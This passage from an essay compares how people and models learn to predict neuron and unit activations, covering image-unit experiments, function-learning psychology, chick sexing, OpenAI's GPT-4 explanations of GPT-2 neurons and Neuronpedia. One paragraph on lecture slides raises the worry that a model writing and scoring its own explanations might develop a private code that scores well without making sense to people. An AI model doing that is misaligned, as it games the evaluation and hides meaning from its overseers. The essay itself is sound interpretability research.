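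In the game, most images would be less extreme ones like these. About 98 of every 100 random photographs would fall between the 1st and 99th percentiles, and a player might see thousands before one as extreme as those in the original trials. But players would learn the true activation of each ordinary image, while the participants saw only extreme examples and had to infer the rest. Practice with this feedback might fix people's difficulty with less extreme images, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

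### Choosing by elimination

Participants can sometimes get the easy trials right without understanding what activates the unit. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments said they looked for the query image that matched the low-activation examples and then chose the other one. *Feature Visualization* had already recommended showing both ends of a unit's range, and in the 2020 study the low-activation examples raised accuracy. The study can't show how much of that gain came from better understanding of the unit and how much from elimination.

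*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people understand newer, general-purpose vision models, criticises the task for this reason. In one of its examples, the low-activation images make it easy to see that the unit doesn't detect corn. People can then solve the trial by grouping similar images, even though it is hard to say what the high-activation images have in common. The study also describes a control experiment that replaces the high-activation examples with images that reveal almost nothing about the unit. If the task measured only understanding of what activates the unit, people should then be right 50% of the time. Any accuracy above that would come from elimination or some other shortcut.

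Borowski and colleagues measured GoogLeNet's activations before ReLU, so the lowest ones were strongly negative. Because ReLU sets all negative values to zero, strongly and slightly negative activations have the same effect on later layers. People may therefore have used a visible pattern in the lowest-activation images that makes no difference to the rest of the network.

The guessing game largely avoids the problem, because knowing that a unit isn't a corn detector would help with little besides pictures of corn.

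### What participants had a chance to learn

None of the three studies reports how accuracy changed from trial to trial, and their designs gave participants little opportunity to learn about a particular unit.

The first experiment by Borowski and colleagues came closest to training people to predict what activates a unit. Participants learned the right answer after every trial and saw most units three times, once with each kind of reference image and once without any, always with new query images. Most said afterwards that they had changed their strategy during the experiment. Lay people in the second experiment said the feedback had helped them find new strategies. In both experiments, participants were mainly learning how to do the task, for example by paying attention to colours or small details, and they could have learned this without getting better at predicting any particular unit.

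At the end of the first experiment, participants repeated six trials from each condition with the same images. Accuracy rose most in the trials without reference images, rose slightly with photographs, and fell slightly with feature visualizations. Since people had already seen the correct answers, and many said they remembered the trials, the improvement probably came more from memory than from understanding. In the second experiment, the researchers also asked participants before and after the main trials how intuitive they found the visualizations of three units. The ratings rose significantly for only one unit.

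Participants in the 2021 experiment got feedback on their answers only during practice. In the main part, they saw each unit once.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues gave feedback throughout but never showed the same unit twice within a task. They also barred people from taking part again, because they regarded learning as a source of bias. A technical fault let some people back in, and the researchers rejected 10,570 responses for this reason alone. The published dataset still includes those responses, so if it records who gave each one and in what order, someone could check whether repeat participants improved. Any improvement would probably reflect general skill at the task, since participants would mostly have seen different units each time.

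The feedback also contained much less information than the game would provide. A coloured frame showed participants which of two images had the higher activation, but not by how much. Someone who completed all 40 main trials in the 2023 study learned the result of one such comparison for each of 40 units, whereas a player would see 40 exact activations of a single unit in 40 rounds of the game.

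## How well people learn an unknown function from feedback

Psychologists have studied a task very close to the guessing game since at least the 1960s. In a function-learning experiment, a person sees an input, guesses a number and then sees the correct number, often hundreds of times. The psychologists make up the functions, which are simpler than network units, so everything below about network units is an inference. But these experiments give people long practice on one function, which the image studies did not.

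### Two hundred guesses

The task most like the game is in *Extrapolation* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997), where 108 students learned how the amount of an unknown substance affects people's level of arousal. On each trial, a bar from 0 to 100 showed the amount. The student guessed the arousal by filling in a second bar, from 0 to 250, and a third bar then showed the correct level. The screen also gave the size of the error and a score of 100 minus the squared error. Each student did this 200 times with one function, which was a straight line, a curve that rises and levels off, or an upside-down U.

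By the end of training, the students' guesses were off by about 2.4 units on average. They had clearly learned both functions, but an error this small is more impressive for the straight line than for the upside-down U, because the line's correct answers varied more. The line was y = 2.2x + 30, and the amounts in training ran from 30 to 70, so the correct answers ran from 96 to 184. Always guessing 140 would have given an average error of about 22. The upside-down U was y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which gives answers between 177 and 210 over the same range, so the best constant guess would have been off by only about 8.

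Without feedback, they were off by 3.2 on new amounts from within the training range, so they hadn't just memorised the answers. It made no significant difference overall whether the 200 trials repeated eight amounts 25 times each or covered 50 amounts four times each. The best learners of the straight line were an exception, with an average error of 1.9 for eight amounts and 5.2 for 50. The overall result is encouraging for the game, in which the same passage or photograph would rarely come up twice.

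In a smaller experiment, DeLosh and colleagues didn't tell the 24 students that the inputs and answers were related, and asked them only to learn each pair. After 60 trials, these students were off by about 5 units, much the same as the earlier students at that stage.

The game is harder in one way, because a player has to discover what to measure before learning how the activation depends on it. The students already knew that only the length of the bar mattered, but a player might have to work out that the unit responds to the amount of fur in a photograph or to how much a comment sounds like a craft blog.

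### The shapes people expect

*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in which people found rising straight lines easier to learn than falling ones, and both easier than curves that change direction. Functions that go up and down repeatedly were especially hard, though not impossible. In one experiment, the average error was 0.18 for a straight line, 0.28 for a quadratic curve and 0.68 for a cyclic function.

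People seem to expect a rising line even when the evidence doesn't point to one. Lucas and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which one person learned a relationship from examples, and that person's answers became the examples for the next person in a chain. Some chains began with a rising line, and others with a falling line, a U shape or random points. People later in the chains tended to end up with the same rising line whatever the first person had seen.

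This bias should mostly help a player learn a unit. Once the player has found the property it detects, more of that property will usually mean a higher activation, and ReLU only adds a flat stretch at zero before the rise. A unit that responded most to medium-length sentences would probably take longer to learn, because its activation would rise and then fall with length.

Expectations can also override what people have learned. In the experiments in the doctoral thesis *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, people tended to fall back on prior knowledge on inputs outside the training range, even if they had learned the training function very well. A player who has correctly learned that a neuron activates on "love the" in craft comments might go back to guessing that it responds to affection when the text comes from an unfamiliar kind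 of website.

### Outside the range of practice

DeLosh and colleagues also tested their students on amounts below 30 and above 70. Most students continued the trend and gave answers well outside the range they had seen in training. The answers had roughly the right shape but were too low for the straight line and too high for the two curves. For the upside-down U, the students who extrapolated in both directions averaged 63 and 81 at the two extremes of the test, although the curve falls to about 2 at the ends of the scale.

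The model that best fitted these answers assumes that people store associations between inputs and answers, and extend a straight line from those associations when an input is unfamiliar. This would explain why people are accurate on familiar inputs and make systematic errors on unfamiliar ones.

The averages hide large differences between people. Of the 36 students who learned the upside-down U, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five did so only at the low end, and two repeated answers from training. DeLosh and colleagues point out that these differences would not have shown up in the training scores or in the answers to new amounts within the training range. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, distinguish exemplar learners, who memorise particular examples and their answers, from rule learners, who look for the regularity behind them. They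 found that working memory capacity was related to which type a person tended to be.

The guessing game would have the same problem if it tested players only on familiar kinds of input, because they might score well either by learning a rule or just by remembering similar passages. But unfamiliar text can be a much harder test than a longer bar. The theme of Nanda's BERT neuron, for example, seemed to change from one dataset to the next, so a player couldn't find the new theme by continuing a trend.

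### Finding the features that matter

In category-learning experiments, people have to work out which features matter. They answer with a label instead of a number, which is comparable to guessing whether a unit activates at all.

The classic experiment is by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, who tested only six people in 1961. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, repeated much of it with 120 students. The eight shapes were squares or triangles, large or small, and filled with solid or dotted lines. Four shapes belonged to each of two categories. Each student saw one shape at a time, chose a category and learned whether the choice was right. Students continued until they had got 32 in a row right or had done 400 trials.

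| What decides the category | Example of a category | Wrong answers, averaged over 400 trials |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | all the squares | 1.0% |
| Two features in combination | squares with solid lines and triangles with dotted lines | 3.2% |
| One feature with an exception (three versions) | the squares, except that one has swapped places with a triangle | 6.1% to 7.5% |
| All three features equally | hardly anything shorter than a list of the four shapes | 14.3% |

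These percentages are calculated as if students made no more errors after reaching the target. Students needed an average of 44 trials for the one-feature rule, 85 for the two-feature rule and between 122 and 134 for the rules with an exception, including the 32 correct answers at the end. Students reached the target in all but six of the 240 attempts, and four of those six were on the hardest problem.

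People took only about a dozen trials to find the one-feature rule, but they had only three features to consider. A photograph has far more features that might matter. Progress may also be invisible until the player finds the right one. Trabasso and Bower's *Component learning* describes people as trying one feature after another, and in its experiments accuracy stayed at 50% until the person suddenly solved the problem.

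Something similar may happen with functions. According to Seow, of Carnegie Mellon University, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer proposed in 1974 that people first look for a suitable kind of rule, then adjust its numbers. Most later theories treat learning as gradual, but Seow reports preliminary evidence of sudden shifts in some learners. If people learn units this way, a player whose score is still flat after 100 rounds might not have thought of forks yet, so the score would not show that the unit is unlearnable.

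Learning also depends on how easily people can separate the features. Students in the 1994 experiment found the two-feature rule easier to learn than a category whose members only resemble one another. In *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, Kurtz (2005) found that this advantage did not hold for items whose features were harder to separate. Units in image models often respond to textures and curves, which have no obvious parts, so the results for squares and triangles may not apply well to them.

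### Measuring how complicated a rule is

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that the order of difficulty reflects the length of the shortest logical formula for each rule, counted as the number of times the formula mentions a feature. "Large and square, or large and triangular" shortens to "large", with a length of 1. "Square and solid, or triangular and dotted" can't be shortened, so its length is 4. The three kinds of rule with an exception all have a length of 6, and the hardest rule has a length of 10.

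Feldman tested 41 kinds of rule on more than 200 people, using drawings of amoebas that differed in features such as the number and size of their nuclei. Accuracy fell as the formulas for the rules got longer. People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled as examples of the species. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy. Feldman's participants saw all the amoebas on one screen, usually for 10 to 20 seconds, and didn't need to remember examples from earlier trials. Players of the guessing game would see one input at a time, so memory would probably matter more.

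Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, extended the idea to regular and highly irregular categories in two dimensions, and again found that description length was a good guide to how hard a category is to learn. Description length might therefore roughly predict which units people can learn, provided someone can describe the unit in terms of features that players notice, which nobody can yet do for many units.

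### "A and B" and "A or B"

One unit might activate only when topics A and B appear together, and another when either appears. Both formulas have length 2, yet experiments going back to the 1960s found "and" rules easier to learn than "or" rules. Feldman attributes this to people preferring the smaller group to have the label. A and B can be present or absent in four combinations, of which "A and B" covers one and "A or B" covers three.

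In the game, the order could easily be reversed, because the four combinations wouldn't come up equally often. Suppose A and B each appear in 1% of inputs, independently. In a session of 200 random inputs, the "or" unit would activate about four times. The "and" unit would activate on one input in 10,000, so about 49 sessions out of 50 would contain no activation. The difference would be smaller for topics that tend to occur together, but for many "and" units, the inputs would have to be selected so that some contain both topics.

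The main danger with the "or" unit, which activates on A or B, is that the player finds A and stops looking. An occasional activation on B would then look like an exception, and people have trouble learning exceptions. In *Recognition of Exceptions and Rule-Consistent Items in the Function Learning Domain*, participants studied 12 pairs of inputs and answers, some on a falling line and others off it. Even after six training sessions, they learned the pairs off the line less well than the pairs on it.

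People can keep two rules apart once they know that there are two. Lucas and colleagues describe firefighters who had learned one relationship between wind, slope and fire speed for ordinary forest fires, and another for fires that crews light deliberately to limit later damage. They chose which relationship to use based on the kind of fire. With an "or" unit, people could use the topic of the passage in the same way, so a polysemantic unit with two clear topics should be learnable. A unit with eight topics would be much harder, especially if some were rare.

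People can also make the opposite mistake. In three experiments from 2004, people behaved as if the examples came from several overlapping straight lines, when a single curve would have explained them. Players might likewise report two meanings for a unit that has only one.

### Twenty weak cues

Some units may add up many small pieces of evidence, none of which settles the matter. Psychologists study this kind of problem with multiple-cue tasks, in which people predict an outcome from several clues and learn after each trial whether they were right. The weather prediction task is a well-known version, and both *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* and *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* describe it. The participant sees some geometric shapes and has to predict sun or rain. Each shape has a hidden weight, and the sum of the weights gives the logarithm of the odds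 of sun:

log(probability of sun / probability of rain) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

If the shapes on the screen have weights of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.4, the sum is 1.1 and the probability of sun is 75%. The best answer is "sun", but the feedback will be "wrong" a quarter of the time. A network unit, by contrast, always gives the same activation for the same input in normal use. But if a player has noticed only some of the cues, the effects of the others will look like noise.

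People combine cues well once they know how reliable each one is. *Human curriculum learning* notes that we know very little about how they learn how much weight to give each cue. It is therefore hard to say how long people would take to learn a unit with twenty cues, but a calculation gives some idea of the difficulty.

Suppose the activation is simply the number of cues present, out of 20, and that each cue is present in half the inputs, independently of the others. To find out whether a particular cue matters, a player could compare the average activation with and without it. The true difference is 1. The other 19 cues vary at the same time and give the activation a standard deviation of √(19 × 0.25) ≈ 2.18, so after n rounds the player's estimate of the difference has a standard error of about

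2 × 2.18 / √n

After 20 rounds, this is 0.97, almost as large as the effect itself. After 200 rounds, it is 0.31, and the cue's effect should be fairly clear to someone who has kept perfect records. The player would have to keep these records for all 20 cues at once, and would have to think of each cue before starting to record it. Since the sum is exact, the feedback contains enough information for a computer with the list of cues to find all the weights from 20 well-chosen rounds, but people would find it hard to use.

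Someone who had found only ten of the 20 cues and weighed them correctly would still get a decent correlation of √(10/20) ≈ 0.71, about the same as the player who thinks the fork neuron responds to all cutlery.

Players may learn better by comparing two items than by seeing each item's exact activation. *What is the airspeed velocity of an unladen swallow?* describes earlier experiments that compared two kinds of training. Some people saw one item at a time and learned its true value. Others saw two items, chose the one with the higher value and learned only whether they were right. Those who compared items later estimated the values of new ones more accurately and relied more on rules. One suggested reason is that people can't memorise examples and their answers without exact values, so they have to look for a rule.

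This is a problem for the game, because showing players the true activation is supposed to be one of its strengths. It also suggests that the coloured frame in the image experiments, which only showed people which query image was correct, might teach them more than such limited information would suggest. A designer could have players alternate between comparing pairs of inputs and guessing activations, and check which kind of practice improves their guesses more.

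### What chick sexers know

Egg producers want to separate male and female chicks within a day of hatching, when the two look almost the same. Professional sexers look briefly at a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five sexers for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*. The sexers estimated that they had taken an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best. They had learned much as a player of the guessing game would, by judging live chicks and having an expert check their answers.

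Biederman had looked at pictures of the bump on and off for almost 20 years without seeing how the sexes differed. He and Shiffrar then asked a sexer who had examined 55 million chicks to circle the important part of each picture. With that help they saw that the bump bulges outwards in males and is flat or curves inwards in females. They put this simple difference on an instruction sheet, with drawings, and gave it to people who had never sexed a chick.

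The novices classified 60.5% of 18 pictures correctly before reading the instruction sheet and 84% about a minute later, after reading it. The five professionals got 72% of the same pictures right. A group that saw the pictures twice without the sheet went from 59% to 54%. The instructions also changed which pictures the novices found difficult. Across the pictures, the correlation between the novices' accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82 after instruction.

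The novices' higher scores don't mean they could do the professionals' job. The pictures mostly showed rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from pictures. With a live bird, they can press on the bump to see its shape better. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type is, the gap narrowed, with the novices at 90% and the professionals at 84%. The comparison group received neither instruction nor feedback, so the experiment shows only that instruction is better than a second look. It doesn't directly compare instruction with practice, although the instruction took only a minute and practice takes several months.

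Biederman and Shiffrar think that chick sexers spend much of the remaining training time learning extremely rare types one by one, and that an album of these types could speed this up. Rare inputs could slow down players of the guessing game in the same way, and an album of those inputs should help them too.

If predicting a unit's activation is like sexing chicks, players would learn much faster with a short description of what to look for and where to find it. Location alone may not be enough. In the 2021 image experiment, people who saw photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch did no better than people who saw whole photographs, and nobody had told them what to look for in the patch. The description would also be hard to write, because most units have no expert to consult, whereas Biederman and Shiffrar could ask someone with 50 years of experience. Some players might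 become experts through the game, and researchers could then ask the best ones to circle the parts of an input they rely on.

Good players might not be able to explain how they do it. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, writes that expert sexers often say they have no idea how they decide and just "see" whether a chick is male or female. The professionals in the 1987 study could say a little more, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. Yet novices given one sheet of instructions and simple drawings did better than the professionals on the pictures, and found many of the same pictures difficult. So a skill that experts can't put into words may still depend largely on a rule that somebody else can write down. This would be less likely for a unit with twenty weak cues, because a full description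 would be nearly as long as its list of weights.

### Getting better at the next unit

Players who want to work their way through a network need practice on one unit to help with another. The 1994 category experiment gives a little evidence that it would. Each student learned two problems, and the researchers told them that the two rules were unrelated. Students still made fewer errors on the second problem, presumably because they had got better at the task in general, for example by learning to check one feature at a time.

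Transfer to less similar tasks is harder. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, an informal literature review based on about 20 hours of reading, concludes that it usually takes a lot of effort, such as a semester-long or year-long course, and that the benefits are small to medium. The review quotes Tetlock and Gardner's claim that bridge players' good judgment about bidding doesn't make them better at forecasting politics or business, but found little research behind it. Moving from one neuron to another in the same layer is a much smaller step than moving from bridge to politics, but the step from neurons in a language model to channels in an image model might not be much smaller.

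One finding in the review favours the game. A 2008 meta-analysis of 2,183 people learning to program or use software compared training that encourages mistakes with training that tries to prevent them. Trainees encouraged to make mistakes did better by 0.44 standard deviations, which put their average above about two-thirds of the other group. The advantage was 0.8 standard deviations on tasks that required trainees to adapt what they had learned. Encouraging mistakes helped only when trainees could tell clearly that they had made one, as players of the game can after every guess.

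The trainers in those studies also encouraged people to think about their mistakes, which the game doesn't require. A player can see that a guess of 5 should have been 0 and move straight on to the next input. Asking players to write a sentence about what went wrong after each large error would slow the game down, but it might help them with both the current neuron and the next one.

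## People and GPT-4 explaining the neurons of a language model

In its 2023 study of GPT-2, OpenAI collected short descriptions of neurons, much like the instruction sheet that helped novices sort chicks. People wrote some of the descriptions and GPT-4 wrote the rest. To test a description, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations. People also judged descriptions, but GPT-4 did the predicting, which is the part of the work most like the guessing game.

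### From activations to words and back

The neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the researchers ran this model on 50,000 pieces of text and explained each neuron using the 20 that activated it most. *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining large language models"), a Chinese summary that quotes much of the paper, describes the next steps.

The researchers converted the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with the neuron's highest recorded activation set to 10 and negative activations set to 0. GPT-4 then received the text as a list of tokens, each with its number, and completed a sentence about the main thing the neuron does. If fewer than 20% of the tokens had a number above 0, the prompt also listed those tokens separately.

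The prompt also contained examples from other neurons, with explanations the researchers had written. One example used the text "the sense of togetherness in our town is strong". The neuron's activation was 3 on "together", 7 on "ness", 1 on "town" and 0 on everything else, and the explanation was "phrases related to community".

GPT-4 then received an explanation and some new text, without the activations, and predicted the activation for each token as a number from 0 to 10. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the researchers averaged the 11 numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-4 gave a 50% chance to 0, 30% to 5 and 20% to 10, the simulated activation would be 0 + 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The average automatically took GPT-4's uncertainty into account, whereas a person playing the guessing game would have to decide how far to hedge.

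The explanation's score was the correlation between the simulated and true activations, so an explanation unrelated to the neuron scores about 0. After the researchers rescale the simulated activations, the simulation accounts for a share of the variation in the true activations equal to the square of the score. A simulation that scores 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variation, and one that scores 0.15 accounts for about 2%. Rescaling shrinks overconfident guesses, and would turn the cutlery player's guesses of 5 into 2.5.

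### How a weak simulator spoils a good explanation

The score depends on the simulator as well as the explanation. To illustrate this with the "togetherness" example, the table shows the neuron's real activations and two invented simulations, both based on the explanation "phrases related to community".

| | together | ness | our | town | Each of the other seven tokens | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
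| Real activation | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| First simulator | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Second simulator | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | −0.07 |

The first simulator treats togetherness as part of community and overestimates "town". The second gives high numbers only to words for places and groups of people, so it misses both parts of "togetherness". The explanation would score below zero in the second case, even though nothing is wrong with it.

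*用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of Chinese-language lecture slides about the study, raises this objection and a more unusual one. If the same model writes and reads the explanations, it might develop a private code that scores well without making sense to people. The researchers wanted the simulator to read an explanation as an ideal human reader would, and they checked the scores against people's judgments partly for this reason.

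*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) kept GPT-4's original explanations for 400 of the neurons and changed only the simulator. An open model with 8 billion parameters had an average score of 0.125, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's. A model called Jev scored about 0.037 higher than GPT-4, but it did no better on a measure that uses only the rank order of the activations. Neither replacement predicted the activations well from these explanations, so the explanations themselves, or the neurons, were probably a large part of the problem.

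### The scores

GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which later analyzed the same data, reports an average score of 0.15. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting.

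One of the better explanations was for a neuron that responds to "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly". In the lecture slides, GPT-4 predicts an activation of 9 on the last word of "if their applications are executed properly". The explanation scored only 0.42, so even a sensible description could leave most of the variation unexplained.

Some of GPT-4's explanations failed because they didn't account for earlier text. It explained one neuron as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", an explanation that scored 0.14. A person noticed that the neuron activated after a spelling mistake. For another neuron, GPT-4 suggested numbers, ordinal terms and possessives, while a person saw that it responded when something broke a pattern. In such cases the activating words may have nothing in common, so players of the guessing game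 would also need to look at the words before the marked token.

Other explanations were too broad. GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to "all", when "not all" was closer. Every text that activated the neuron contained "all", and GPT-4 had no examples in which "all" appeared without activating it. The researchers could fix some mistakes like this by asking GPT-4 to invent possible counterexamples, running them through GPT-2 and letting GPT-4 revise its explanation, which raised the scores. Adding text with weaker activations to the original prompt lowered the scores. As in Nanda's method, examples helped when they tested a particular idea.

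Scores also tended to be lower in later layers, which OpenAI suggested might be harder to explain, and they fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models. Some neurons may have no short explanation, because they are polysemantic or respond to a concept people have no word for. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which reviews the study, describes neurons that activated on "five or six different things with no discernible pattern".

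The researchers also looked for directions, or combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain. They started with a random direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 and had GPT-4 explain and simulate it. They then adjusted the direction to match the simulation more closely, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. Part of the improvement comes from fitting the direction to the explanation. The result shows that GPT-2 has directions that are easy to describe, but not that it uses them for anything important.

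### Ordinary text and highly activating text

The score depends heavily on the text used for the test. As with the fork neuron, a small random sample may contain few activations to predict. Random text can also include several of a polysemantic neuron's meanings, while the text that activates the neuron most may show only one. The researchers therefore calculated some scores on random text alone and others on a mixture of random and top-activating text. The scores on the mixture were higher.

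A simplified case shows how this can happen even if the explanation stays the same. Suppose a neuron is on for 1% of tokens in random text and off for the rest. The simulator marks 90% of the tokens for which the neuron is on, and wrongly marks 1% of the others. The correlation is then about 0.65. If the neuron is on for 10% of tokens in top-activating text, and the simulator's error rates stay the same, the correlation rises to 0.89 because there are far more correct marks for every false alarm.

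A score of 0.8 on the mixture therefore means the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behavior when it is highly active. Predictions could be worse on ordinary text, as they were for less extreme images in the image experiments.

The researchers also used a more demanding test, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running, and measured how much GPT-2's predictions of the next token changed. They compared this with the change caused by setting the neuron to its average activation throughout:

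ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with the average activation)

A simulation that leaves GPT-2's predictions unchanged scores 1, and one that disrupts them as much as the average activation does scores 0. Explanations with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.6 on the mixed text and 0.3 on random text, where the simulated activations still caused 70% as much disruption as the average activation. A player with a correlation of 0.9 could therefore still be missing details that affect the model's predictions.

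*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found even less causal effect with a different test. It treated each explanation as a claim that GPT-2 uses the neuron to represent a certain concept, and checked this by changing the neuron's activation. Even for the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident, the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind claimed. One possible reason is that a neuron can activate on a concept that other neurons also represent, so changing that one neuron has little effect on how the model uses the concept.

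### What the people did

OpenAI lists two kinds of experiment with contractors. In one, contractors wrote explanations, which were then simulated and scored in the same way as GPT-4's. According to the lecture slides, the contractors' explanations averaged 0.18, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4's.

In the other experiment, people rated and ranked five explanations of the same neuron. They saw the text that the simulator had received, with colours showing the real activations, and judged how well each explanation described the pattern. GPT-4's explanations tended to be very similar, so the researchers varied the prompts or asked for several possibilities at once. People generally preferred the explanations with higher scores. This is some evidence against a private code, and it suggests the scores are useful for comparing explanations even when all the scores are low.

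Neither task required anyone to predict an activation. Atkinson and Feucht write that the simulators had not reached human performance, "as measured by human evaluation". They are probably referring to how closely the scores agreed with people's judgments of the explanations, although the wording suggests a comparison between human and machine simulators. The paper's list of contributions doesn't include an experiment with a human simulator.

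The average of 0.18 measures how well GPT-4 could predict activations from people's descriptions. The contractors might have predicted the activations better themselves. Someone who writes "activates after a spelling mistake" may know which mistakes count and how long the effect lasts, but can't fit that into a short explanation. Or the contractors might have done worse, because finding a pattern in coloured text is easier than guessing a number for every token without the colours. The study's results don't show which is true.

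People's explanations raised the average score by only 0.03 over GPT-4's, and both averages correspond to roughly 2% or 3% of the variation in the activations. If GPT-4's poor writing had been the main problem, people's explanations should have scored much better. The low scores probably came mostly from the simulator, the neurons or the attempt to describe the neurons briefly. People's explanations could also have been flawed, since the contractors who wrote them were not experts on the neurons.

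### Puzzles with a known answer

A low score for a real neuron can mean that the explanation is bad or that the neuron has no short explanation. To tell these cases apart, the researchers made "neuron puzzles", for which they knew the correct explanation in advance. For example, a puzzle could show an artificial neuron that activates on "May" only when it means the month. An explainer that answers "the word May" has missed that condition.

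Researchers can also use the puzzles to judge an explanation without a simulator, by comparing it with the correct one. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, a later study of different ways to prompt GPT-4, did this with three explanations per puzzle from each prompt.

One person, Rajan Troll, provided a human baseline for OpenAI's puzzles. A single solver can show that a puzzle can be solved from its clues, but not how well people do in general. A larger group would be useful for the guessing game, because researchers could compare players' guesses and descriptions with a known rule.

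### Neuronpedia as a game

When OpenAI's study came out, one reader suggested turning the search for explanations into a crowdsourced game, with GPT-4 checking the players' answers. Neuronpedia, which launched later in 2023, worked roughly like this. Its developer built the first version in about three weeks, using OpenAI's data and tools and Nanda's Neuroscope, and hoped that millions of people would play every day. Players needed no technical knowledge.

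In each round, the player saw one neuron and the pieces of text that activated it most. The neurons came from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL. The player could vote for an existing explanation, write a new one or skip the neuron. A vote took the player to the next neuron. New explanations got an automated score, which players could try to beat. An advanced mode also let people type their own text and see how the neuron responded.

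Each automated score cost about $0.24, which the developer paid from personal savings, so the site limited players to three new explanations a day at first and later to ten. Scoring a guess in the guessing game would be much cheaper, since it only requires running the small model and comparing two numbers.

Players also earned a point for voting or skipping, whatever the quality of their choice. One player complained that the points for skipping made the score meaningless. The developer explained that rewarding only votes would encourage people to vote for bad explanations. Players saw existing explanations before writing their own, and several worried that this would influence them. Hiding the explanations would have made the answers more independent, but the developer expected it to produce more duplicates.

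The evidence about the quality of the answers is anecdotal. One player found that many neurons responded to particular keywords or turns of phrase, while most of the automatic suggestions described vague topics. Another was sure that "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings" was wrong for a neuron, but couldn't find a good alternative. In comments on Neuronpedia, one player complained that "the correct answer got a very low ranking". The player may have been wrong about the answer, but a weak simulator could also cause a correct answer to rank low.

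Some players tested their ideas carefully, much as Nanda does when investigating neurons. One suspected that a neuron responded to "the" in titles, and wrote a sentence about two characters from the game *Diablo*, Itherael the Archangel of Fate and Deckard Cain the Elder. The neuron activated on "the" in both names, though only weakly in the second. The player couldn't explain why it also responded strongly to names such as "Zeus" and "Obi-Wan".

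Neuronpedia mainly gave people practice at finding what several pieces of text had in common and describing it in a few words. The guessing game would give them practice at predicting how strongly a neuron responds to new text. A Neuronpedia player who wrote "titles with 'the'" didn't have to predict whether "Cain the Elder" would produce a 2 or a 9. Neuronpedia's automated score measured how useful a player's words were to a simulator, but it didn't show which tokens the player had misunderstood, whereas the guessing game shows the error on every token.

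One early commenter expected people to also predict activations from explanations, as GPT-4 had done. One player could have written an explanation, such as "titles with 'the'", for others to use in guessing activations. Their errors would have shown whether people could understand and apply the explanation. A comparison with a control group that had no explanation could also have shown how much it helped.

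### From neurons to dictionary features

The developer knew from the start that single neurons might be the wrong thing to explain, and Nanda and other researchers raised the same concern after the launch. Many neurons were polysemantic, and Nanda suggested a button for reporting a "polysemantic mess". Players proposed writing two meanings in one explanation, such as the letter c in the middle of a word or the names of towns near Berlin. This could work for two meanings, but the developer noted that it would become unwieldy for four or five.

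Another commenter reported that dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, had found directions that were easier to interpret than neurons. The developer made adding such directions a high priority, and Neuronpedia later became a research tool for sparse autoencoders. The criticism of neurons probably explains much of this change. The cost of scoring may also have contributed, since a popular game would have cost far more than one person could pay.

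By 2026, Neuronpedia had pages for individual dictionary features, along with tools for changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its features and for tracing how features affect one another. On the page for feature 24238 in GPT-2 small, GPT-3.5 Turbo explained the feature as "explanations or justifications", and GPT-4o mini explained it as "phrases that involve the concept of explanation". A bot requested the second explanation, so a person no longer had to start the process.

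## Automated explanation and scoring after GPT-4

After GPT-4 began writing and simulating explanations, researchers automated much of the remaining human work in these experiments. A program can now do the two-choice task with images, and language models can test an explanation with far less compute than a simulation requires.

### A program that does the two-choice task

The 2023 experiment with nine image models cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 units, or about $16 per unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a calculation that uses DreamSim, a model its developers fine-tuned on people's judgments to rate how similar two images look.

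For each query image, the program calculates

d = average similarity to the high-activation reference images − average similarity to the low-activation ones

It then estimates the chance of a correct choice as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(d₁ − d₂)))

where d₁ belongs to the query image with the high activation and d₂ to the other one. The constant α controls how quickly p approaches 100% as the difference grows. The researchers chose its value using people's results for 5% of the units in the 2023 data.

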